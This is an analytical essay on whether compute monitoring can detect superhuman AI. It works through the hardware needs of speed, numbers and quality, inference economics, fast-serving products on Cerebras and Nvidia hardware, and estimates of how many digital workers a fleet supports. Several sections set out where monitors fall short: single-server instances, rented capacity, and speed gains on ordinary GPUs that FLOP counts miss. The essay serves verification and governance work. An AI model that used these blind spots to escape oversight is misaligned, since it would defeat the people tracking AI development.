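# How much compute superhuman speed, numbers and quality need, and whether compute monitoring can see them

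## Three ways to be superhuman and what each runs on

Compute monitoring is the attempt to track the development and use of AI through the hardware it runs on. Modern AI models need specialised chips, which are physical goods that companies make, sell, install in buildings and supply with electricity. People who want early warning of a superhuman system therefore monitor the chips. How much warning they get depends on what the system needs. It might surpass people by working faster, by running as many copies that work together, or by solving problems that people cannot, and there is no reason to expect these to need the same number of chips in the same arrangement.

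### Bostrom's three forms

The division comes from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, where "much" means something like several orders of magnitude. His example is a human brain emulated in software at ten thousand times its natural speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom's example is a planet with our technology and a million times our population. It would have hundreds of thousands of people as brilliant as Einstein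 alive at once, though no individual would be smarter than a brilliant human.

Quality superintelligence is the least clear of the three, as Bostrom admits. It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking, as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom says that human brains probably have less raw computing power than the brains of some larger animals. On his account, humans are smarter because of how their brains are organised, so a large gain in quality does not necessarily require a large gain in hardware.

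Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two, so he calls their "indirect reach" equal. Their direct reach, meaning what each can do as it stands, differs. Speed suits long chains of steps that have to happen in order. A collective does best on problems that split into parts that different members can solve and check separately. Some problems may not split this way because everything in them depends on everything else, and Bostrom suspects that a quality superintelligence could solve some of these while a loose collective of any size could not. He also thinks a collective that integrates tightly enough may gradually become a single mind of higher quality.

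One objection is that quality is just speed, because a person with paper and unlimited time can carry out, step by step, any computation that a smarter system can. The usual reply is that carrying out a procedure is different from finding it. Someone with a very fast computer but no idea what to program would still be stuck. Speed also shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a better method can make an infeasible task easy.

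Speed and numbers are also hard to separate. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, argued in *Superintelligence 5* that a comparable fast mind can do nearly anything a collective can, and at least as well, because the collective has to split the task and spend time on communication among its members. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. She makes one exception, for diversity, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches, though she notes that a single fast system could also vary its approach over time. The comments below her post show how little anyone knows about the returns to numbers. One commenter claimed, from counts he had not published, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders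 of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the organisation of science. Another, who had worked on graphene, answered that the simple experiments were gone and each new one was harder than the last, which would also explain the fall.

A system can have a *speed advantage*, a *collective advantage* or a *quality advantage* over people in some kind of work long before it meets Bostrom's demanding definitions of superintelligence. These weaker terms are the useful ones for estimating hardware needs.

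Real systems mix the three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains that a developer with more computing power can run more copies of a model, let each copy reason for longer, train a smarter model and run fewer copies of it, or combine these options. An observer therefore can't tell from a chip alone which advantage it supports.

### What happens when a model runs

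A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks a question or an agent takes a step.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because the whole prompt is available from the start, but they have to generate the answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it.

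The standard rule is that a model uses about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per active parameter for each token, because each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has about 700 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token, so each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of AI hardware, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is enough arithmetic for more than 13,000 such tokens per second.

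No single stream of text comes near that rate, because the model's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has almost no room to keep them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that the cache on an H100 holds about 50 megabytes, while each of the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 takes 1.75 gigabytes. The processor therefore has to fetch the weights again for every token. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language companion to Erdil's paper. So a model that fills that memory and uses all its parameters for each token can write at most about 42 tokens per second in one stream, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

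The remedy is batching. Once the weights are on their way through the processor, it can apply them to many streams instead of one. For the simplest case, a model on one chip with short texts and every parameter active, Erdil writes the time per token as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes that each one occupies, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the chip's FLOP per second and *b* the batch, the number of streams the chip serves at once. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights and does not depend on the batch. The right-hand term is the time for arithmetic and grows with it. Until the two are equal, an extra stream costs almost nothing. They meet at

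$$b^* = \frac{pC}{2B}$$

On an H100 with two-byte weights, running more streams at once saves money up to about 300 streams, whatever the size of the model. Beyond that, each added stream only slows the others.

Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need larger batches, because the chips must read nearly all the parameters but each stream uses only a fraction of them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, estimated that an efficient batch for such a model has two to three thousand streams, or roughly 128,000 tokens per second for the whole system. He said that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times more per token. The host noted that some coding tools charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, which Pope attributed mainly to batch size.

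Memory limits how many streams can be batched together. The streams share the model's weights, but each needs its own KV cache, a stored record of the text so far that saves the chips from processing the whole text again at each step. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the cache size for Llama 2 13B, whose weights take 26 gigabytes. One stream of 8,192 tokens needs a cache of 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such streams take more memory than the weights. The chapter then assumes a cache one-fifth that size and calculates what eight of Google's TPU v5e chips could produce in theory. A single stream would get about 240 tokens per second. With 64 streams, each would get about 59 tokens per second, for a total of 3,757, nearly sixteen times the output of one stream.

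The other way to gain speed is to split the model over more chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. In a simplified model of H100s, Erdil finds the fastest number of chips for each language model, ignoring cost. Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 chips, and the older and larger GPT-3 peaks at 148 on 42 chips. Adding more chips would make a stream slower. He also derives a rule of thumb that the time per token rises with the square root of the parameter count. Measurements on three of Google's PaLM models fit it well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. So if higher quality comes from a larger model, it will be somewhat slower on the same hardware. Engineers can partly offset this with hardware designed for fast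 serving, or with speculative decoding, which checks several guessed tokens in one pass and which Epoch AI credits with up to double the speed at no extra cost.

### Three footprints

The phrase "the compute behind a model" can mean any of three quantities, and people often switch between them when they argue about monitoring.

The creation footprint is the compute used for training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, according to a rule from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that a MatX research post restates. The minimum footprint is the smallest set of chips that can usefully run one instance, meaning a single running copy with its own stream of text. Memory usually determines this minimum, because the chips have to hold all the weights, including those inactive for the current token. The fleet footprint is all the compute a developer owns or rents.

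A hypothetical model shows how much they differ. Suppose it has 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and each parameter takes one byte. Its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, using H100s at 40 percent of their peak rate. In use, each instance works on a long text and needs 2 gigabytes of cache.

| Footprint | How to work it out | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 6 × 20 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 chips for about 70 days |
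| Minimum | 400 GB of weights ÷ 80 GB per chip = 5 chips, plus room for caches | one server of 8 chips |
| Fleet | 12,500 servers × 100 instances each | 100,000 chips for 1.25 million instances |

Memory limits each server to about a hundred instances. Its eight chips hold 640 gigabytes, of which the weights take 400 and the caches for a hundred instances take 200. The server must read those 600 gigabytes to produce one token for every instance. This takes about 23 milliseconds, so each instance writes about 44 tokens per second at best. The arithmetic for the same step takes half a millisecond. An estimate of the number of instances based only on the chips' FLOP would therefore be far too high, because the server runs out of memory long before it reaches its arithmetic limit.

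The minimum hardware needed is almost the same for one instance as for a hundred, because even one needs the whole server. Paying for a server to run a single instance makes little financial sense for a company selling tokens, but someone who wants one very capable system for a private purpose may not mind.

The creation footprint is large but temporary, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids it. Training-compute thresholds in law count only this footprint. After training, the thousand chips in the example could run 12,500 instances of the model they trained. Erdil notes that the cumulative cost of running language models has grown to rival, and in some cases exceed, the cost of training them.

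The number of chips in a fleet is also a poor guide to the number of AI workers it can run, even when the chip count is exact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the hardware available for inference was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the population of AI instances grow 25 times a year. New chips would account for only a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 10 would come from better software and smaller models, which can't be seen in photographs.

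Bostrom's three forms have different hardware needs. A speed advantage takes more chip time per token because each instance shares its hardware with fewer others. A collective advantage takes more instances, which need more servers once the first is full. The needs of a quality advantage are harder to predict because it may come from a larger training run, a bigger model with a bigger minimum footprint, longer reasoning by one instance, or a better design that needs no extra hardware.

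### How an outsider can learn of compute

Someone outside a company has, broadly, five ways to find out about its computing.

The most familiar way to monitor compute is to observe sites physically. Data centers are large buildings with heavy power connections and cooling equipment, and they give off heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another's compliance, proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared, to find hidden AI data centers, preferably along with inspections of suspect sites. It also suggests using suppliers' records, since a data center contains many specialised components besides its chips. This evidence can show that computing capacity exists and roughly how much, but it reveals little about who is using the capacity and nothing about what they are using it for.

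Advanced AI chips could in principle be counted at the factory, because few companies can make them. One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a registry in which companies in key parts of the chip supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier. Records of sales and resales could then link chips to their owners, and location checks could show where the chips are. The owner is not always the user, though, because much of the world's computing is rented out.

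Cloud customer records can help fill that gap. A cloud company knows which account rented how many chips, for how long, and who paid. If it checks identities properly, it also knows who is behind the account. It may be able to guess the purpose from the size and length of the rental, since a thousand chips working in lockstep for seventy days look like training. But billing records don't show what the customer's software is doing on those chips.

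In its reports, a developer states what it trained, how much compute it used and how the model did in tests. These reports are the easiest way to learn what the model can do, which is the most important question. But they depend on the developer being honest and testing for the right things, and a developer that is hiding its work won't file any.

In workload inspection, people or devices inside the data center examine what the chips are running. In principle, an inspector could tell training from inference and identify which model is in use and how many instances of it are running, but would still have to test the model to learn what it can do. Some milder measures are also called inspection, but they check only the hardware and don't reveal the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes security cameras that would confirm that nobody removes,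 adds or modifies chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure that a data center has no hidden rooms with undeclared chips.

All five work best when the computing is concentrated in AI chips at a few sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that if training spread over thousands of consumer devices ever became highly effective, it would undermine the methods that focus on AI chips. In that case, the paper proposes relying on people instead, because such a scattered operation would probably need many accomplices.

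A common claim about superhuman AI is that compute monitoring can detect a collective advantage but not a quality advantage. Outdoing human institutions by numbers takes a very large number of instances, and the million in the example above fill thousands of servers, with the buildings, purchases and power supply to match. A single instance of a brilliant model fits on one server, which could sit in an office basement or be rented from a cloud company like any ordinary customer's. The claim assumes that numbers matter only when they are enormous, and that detecting a fleet reveals what its instances are doing. It also assumes that superhuman quality needs only a minimal footprint, without long, compute-heavy reasoning for each answer, and that the model's training run either went unnoticed or no longer matters.

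## Speed: GPT-5.6 Sol on wafer-sized chips

The common claim about monitoring leaves out the advantage of speed, which companies already sell as a separate product. On August 13, 2026, OpenAI announced Ultrafast, a service for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it then described as its most intelligent model. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), a small group of customers would get up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service. The hardware comes from Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips.

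Cerebras (2026) says this is the same GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI runs on GPUs, with the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings. If so, Ultrafast is close to a pure case of speed, since only the time per token changes. But the figures come from the two companies behind the service, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published no method for calculating how many requests reach the maximum speed.

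The claimed ratio implies that the standard service writes about 54 tokens per second. Erdil recalls that a few years ago, 10 tokens per second counted as fast enough because it matched human reading speed. Ultrafast writes at 75 times that speed, though this doesn't mean it finishes work 75 times faster.

### From faster tokens to faster work

Cerebras also reports speedups on whole tasks. On a sample from GDP-Val, a set of professional assignments that includes legal, financial and engineering work, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster than the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, it completed successful work 6.9 times faster.

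Both gains fall well short of 14 because only the writing speeds up. An agent also waits for its tools to run, for other companies' systems to respond and for the chips to process its prompt. Suppose writing takes a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With *s* = 14, a gain of 5.6 means that writing took about 88 percent of the original time. In a one-hour task, that is 53 minutes of writing and 7 minutes of other work. Ultrafast cuts the writing to just under 4 minutes but doesn't shorten the other work, so the task takes about 11 minutes. Even if writing were instant, those 7 minutes would remain, so the task could never go more than about 8.7 times faster. For the exam questions, the same calculation gives a writing share of about 92 percent. These shares assume that the service always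 runs at its maximum speed. If it typically runs slower, writing took a larger share.

Reading long prompts accounts for some of the remaining time. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long GPT-5.6 Sol takes to return its first token with reasoning switched off. Its fitted curve gives about 1.2 seconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens, 4 seconds for 250,000 and 18 seconds for 850,000. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that Cerebras's hardware is not well suited to this reading stage. If Ultrafast reads no faster than the standard service, an answer of 750 tokens to a prompt of 250,000 would take about 5 seconds instead of 18. The user would get the answer only 3.5 times faster, even though the model would write it 14 times faster.

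How much time Ultrafast saves therefore depends on the work. OpenAI says its researchers often launch experiments overnight and review them in the morning, and that Ultrafast is starting to allow several rounds in a working day. That is plausible if most of the overnight run is spent on the model's writing. If an experiment has to train another model for eight hours, Ultrafast saves very little time.

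### Why more GPUs stop helping

Splitting a model over more GPUs speeds it up only to a point. To find that point, Erdil divides the time per token into four parts: arithmetic, reading the weights from memory, sending data between GPUs, and latency. The time to send data depends on how much data there is, while latency is a fixed delay that comes with every operation, however small. Adding GPUs shortens the arithmetic and the reading, but the GPUs spend longer waiting for one another.

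In a standard design, the GPUs wait to pool their partial results four times in every layer, or 320 times per token for a model with 80 layers. With one common communication protocol, each exchange on a server of eight H100s takes about 30 microseconds, even if it carries a single byte. At that rate, 320 exchanges would take 9.6 milliseconds, which alone would limit the model to about 104 tokens per second. Faster protocols reduce the delay, but it still grows as more GPUs take part.

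In a simplified version of the model, which ignores the third part, Erdil writes the time per token on *G* GPUs, at an efficient batch size, as

$$t = 2kh\left(\sqrt{G}-1\right) + \frac{pN}{GB}$$

Here *k* is the number of exchanges per token and *h* is the time for a message to pass from one GPU to its neighbour, about one microsecond. As before, *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes that each occupies and *B* the memory bandwidth of one GPU. The square root appears because each exchange involves roughly √*G* of the GPUs, which pass their results around a ring. The first term is waiting and the second is reading. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with two bytes per parameter, the formula gives:

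| GPUs | Waiting | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | about 160 |

Going from 26 GPUs to 100 makes the model about a third slower. By then there is hardly any reading time left to save. Erdil notes that without latency, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token. The amount of data sent matters much less than latency, because it becomes the main delay only at batches of about 500 or more streams per GPU, which nobody would choose for fast service.

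The square-root rule, that speed falls with the square root of a language model's size, comes from this model. So does a second rough rule, that speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 runs at 400 tokens per second. The 405-billion-parameter version is about 51 times as large, and the square root of 51 is about 7.1, so the square-root rule predicts 56 tokens per second. Erdil found this consistent with what leading providers achieved on Nvidia hardware. By the cube-root rule, memory eight times as fast only doubles the speed, because it shortens the time spent reading from memory but not the time spent waiting. A fourteenfold gain from memory alone would need about 2,700 times the bandwidth.

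Both rules are for models that use all their parameters for every token, so they are only approximate for most of the recent large models. But they explain why a hardware designer who wants a very large gain in speed has to reduce waiting time as well as reading time.

### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras's design reduces both. Its WSE-3 processor has 44 gigabytes of memory spread across the wafer, beside its 900,000 cores. According to Cerebras, this memory delivers a total of 21 petabytes per second. At that rate, a wafer could read all its memory in about 2 microseconds, while an H100 would take 24 milliseconds to read its own.

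The drawback is that a wafer holds little more than half as much data as an H100, so a large model needs many wafers. Cerebras splits the model between layers, putting the first few on one machine, the next few on a second and so on. For each token, the machines pass along only the intermediate results, which are tiny compared with the weights. This replaces most of the hundreds of exchanges in a GPU cluster with one handover between each machine and the next. Xie and colleagues put the network delay at 5 microseconds on the CS-3, the machine built around the WSE-3. With 23 machines, the handovers would take about 0.1 milliseconds per token, a small part of the 1.3 milliseconds available for each token at 750 tokens per second.

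The wafers must hold the whole model before it can write a single token this way. For an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, the minimum follows from the 44 gigabytes on each wafer:

| | 4 bits per parameter | 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 500 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Wafers | 12 | 23 |
| Power, CS-3 | 276 kW | 529 kW |
| Power, CS-4 | 500–540 kW | 1,000–1,080 kW |

The CS-3 figures are based on 23 kilowatts per machine, from Xie and colleagues. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives the same maximum for the previous model. The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, has three wafers in each rack, and Xie and colleagues estimate that a rack uses 125 to 135 kilowatts. The CS-4 runs the same wafer as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed, so the minimum number of wafers stays the same, but the power they use almost doubles.

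These minimums leave hardly any room for users' KV caches. In a fuller estimate, Xie and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 machines for texts of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once, which comes to more than $20 million of equipment and a megawatt of power. They expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of its usual maximum, but Cerebras says it uses the same context configuration as the standard service.

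One server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The model would run more slowly there than on Cerebras's hardware, where it needs a dozen machines in six racks. So a large speed advantage can raise the minimum amount of hardware well above what a single slow instance needs.

Many users can share the machines, so the cost per user is far below that high minimum. While the second machine works on one user's token, the first can start on another's. A line of 23 machines therefore needs at least 23 streams to keep every machine busy. When the 40-machine system handles 256 requests at once, each request's share is roughly $80,000 of equipment and 4 kilowatts of power. Ordinary customers can share the system, but anyone who wants a private, very fast instance has to buy or rent all of it.

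### What faster service costs

Anthropic began offering a faster version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude*, lists its prices as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against the usual $5 and $25. After a short introductory discount, customers paid six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for Cerebras, claims that Ultrafast is five times faster than Anthropic's fast mode for the later Opus 4.8.

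OpenAI charges different prices for different speeds. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed and promises enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra* lists Fast mode at twice the standard price and two other options, Batch and Flex, at half the standard price.

On September 30, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to Astra. In *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), the Chinese technology news site IT之家 took the prices from OpenAI's official information and reported a speed of 300 tokens per second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists both faster modes as open to all Astra users, and Ultrafast as also available for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

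| Service | Speed against standard | Price against standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times | $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 times | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 6 times in the API, 8 in Codex | 6 times | $300 |

Prices are a poor guide to how much more hardware fast service uses. OpenAI charges a much smaller premium than Anthropic did for a similar gain in speed, and companies set prices partly by what customers will pay. Erdil says real costs per token vary much more widely than in his simplified model, where the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. He calls that result unrealistic because the model leaves out limits on network bandwidth.

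At the Ultrafast price, one instance writing 300 tokens per second without a pause would cost $324 an hour in output tokens. That is expensive for a chatbot, but a company or government with an urgent problem could afford it and would not need to buy hardware.

### What a monitor would see

If very fast service had to run on wafer-sized chips, it would be fairly easy to find, because few companies make such hardware and the biggest orders are public. Diario TI reports that OpenAI and Cerebras announced an agreement in January 2026 to add 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages through 2028. That could power about 32,000 CS-3 machines at 23 kilowatts each, if none of it went to cooling or other equipment. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) puts Cerebras's total order backlog at $25.4 billion. A private buyer of only a dozen wafers would attract much less attention,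 but would still appear in the supplier's sales records and in any chip registry that covered wafers.

The September launch weakened this argument. Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which many AI companies use. Harris (2026), who writes for Nvidia, says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it generates tokens up to 8 times faster than Astra's standard mode. Harris credits improvements in inference software, which OpenAI says its own models helped to make. Six weeks earlier, Xie and colleagues had expected Blackwell GPUs to reach at most 200 tokens per second per user in theory and about 100 in practice. If OpenAI's figure of 300 is right, better software had already raised the chips' speed above that theoretical limit.

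A monitor can't rule out fast instances by checking that a developer owns no special hardware, because the developer can use the same GPUs to serve many users slowly or fewer users quickly. The building, chips and purchase records are the same in both cases, so the monitor would need to see the workload or measure the service's speed to tell the difference.

Even when the hardware is visible, the usual unit for counting it can be misleading. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many FLOP they perform per second. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP per second for the WSE-3, or 125 × 10^15, and TechRadar equates this to about 62 H100s. But the advertised figure is for sparse computation, in which the processor skips multiplications by zero. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives the faster CS-4 wafer 250 petaFLOP per second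 on sparse calculations and only 25 on ordinary ones. It also reports that the CS-4 exactly doubled the computing power of each wafer, which puts the WSE-3 at 12.5. How many H100s one wafer equals then depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | WSE-3 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 44 GB | 80 GB | 0.55 |
| Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 12.5 petaFLOP per second | about 1 petaFLOP per second | 12.5 |
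| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB per second | 3.3 TB per second | about 6,400 |

The 12 wafers for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits have the arithmetic throughput of 150 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 76,000, a difference of about 500 times. The wafers are fast because of their memory bandwidth, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

Counting bandwidth instead would overstate the gain in speed. OpenAI claims at most a fourteenfold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, far less than the 6,400-fold difference in bandwidth. Xie and colleagues make the same comparison for the CS-4, which its maker markets as having about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip but at most 30 times the speed per user. Speed therefore has to be measured directly, as the number of tokens per second one instance writes.

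A FLOP count does capture some increases in speed. The CS-4 doubles both the wafer's arithmetic speed and its bandwidth, so the change would show up in a registry that recorded FLOP per second, but not in one that only counted wafers. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models, and Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes a plan to keep doubling token speed every year.

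The total FLOP a job uses doesn't show how fast it ran. If a model has 20 billion active parameters, writing a million tokens takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is 40 seconds of an H100's peak output. The total is the same whether the model writes 54 tokens per second and finishes in just over five hours, or writes 750 and finishes in 22 minutes. Start and finish times would show the difference, but probably only the developer or the data center's operator has them.

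## Numbers: how many workers OpenAI's chips could run

A collective advantage needs many instances, which need many chips, so it should be the easiest of the three advantages to find. How easy depends on how much work each chip can do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated this for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025). They called the calculation speculative, but they give every step, so readers can see where the uncertainty enters.

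Their unit is the digital worker, which is enough model output to match what one person does in an eight-hour working day. The number of digital workers can differ from the number of running instances, because an instance running around the clock might do several people's work on one kind of task and less than one person's on another.

### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI used reports in The Information, a technology news outlet, to estimate that OpenAI's whole fleet was about 1.1 million H100e. About 480,000 H100e (44 percent) went to inference. At their full 16-bit rate, these chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that they use faster 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic but reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak rate, and estimated about 10^25 FLOP a day.

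Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by that range gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then estimated the same number from ChatGPT's usage instead of from chips. ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the growth rate suggested 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface brings the total to 20 trillion. The tokens per message and the added quarter are both assumptions, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Combining the two methods gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July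 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI converted tokens into workdays in two ways. In the first, it assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. In the second, it used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, so an eight-hour workday of such tasks would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

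| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The results differ so much because nobody knows how many tokens of GPT-5's output replace one token of human thinking, and the ratio varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need for thinking, but on METR's tasks GPT-5 appears to need more tokens than a human.

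Combining the two conversions gives a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figure in the published abstract is "tens of millions", which is inside the interval but higher than the median in the text.

Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But the estimate covers only tasks the models can already do. Running more copies of GPT-5 doesn't necessarily help with the parts of a job it can't do, and Epoch AI says OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. OpenAI's later models can do more, so the same calculation now applies to a wider range of work.

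The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday. At the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, a digital worker costs about $27 a day. A customer who owns no chips could buy a million workdays of output for about $27 million, if OpenAI had spare capacity and agreed to sell it.

### Why counting brains gives 100,000

An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. One common guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers by this method. Epoch AI's article describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger.

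Part of the gap arises because the brain-based method counts 24 hours of brain activity a day for each worker, although people work for only about eight. Correcting this triples the estimate to roughly 350,000 workers.

The remaining factor of 20 arises because the token-based estimate allows less compute for a day's work than the brain-based one. A brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 does a workday's tasks with 2.7 million tokens at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

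This doesn't show that GPT-5 is more efficient than a brain in general, because a brain can do tasks that GPT-5 can't. The brain's FLOP rate is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges. For a monitor, the token-based method is more useful because it starts from the compute a model uses on a task. The brain-based number would stay the same even if engineers could run the same model on half the hardware.

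### Tokens per chip

Epoch AI's figures also give a conversion from chips to model output:

$$\frac{19 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens per day}}{480{,}000\ \text{H100e} \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds per day}} \approx 460\ \text{tokens per second per H100e}$$

If the daily total were 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the result would be about 240 to 2,400. This result is an average over a large fleet that serves many users in big batches. A single server running one instance would produce far less per chip, while a small model running in big batches could produce far more. At the median, one H100e supports about 15 digital workers.

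The conversion lets anyone rescale the estimate as fleets grow. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was about four and a half times its fleet a year earlier. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, it had reached 1.2 million by the end of September, close to the 1.1 million in the digital-worker estimate.

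Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. Half of 1.74 million H100e is 870,000. At 460 tokens per second each, these would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, enough for 13 million digital workers. Scaling the original interval the same way gives a range from about 700,000 to more than 500 million workers. These figures still assume a model like GPT-5, with the same compute per token and the same number of tokens per task.

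They also assume that an H100e does the same amount of inference whichever chip provides it, which is becoming less true. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Their total capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times, but their peak 8-bit arithmetic only 2.6 times. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Li's model estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent already has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache. This depends heavily on memory, and the model gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the capacity of the older H200. When Epoch AI checked these estimates against the performance of the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

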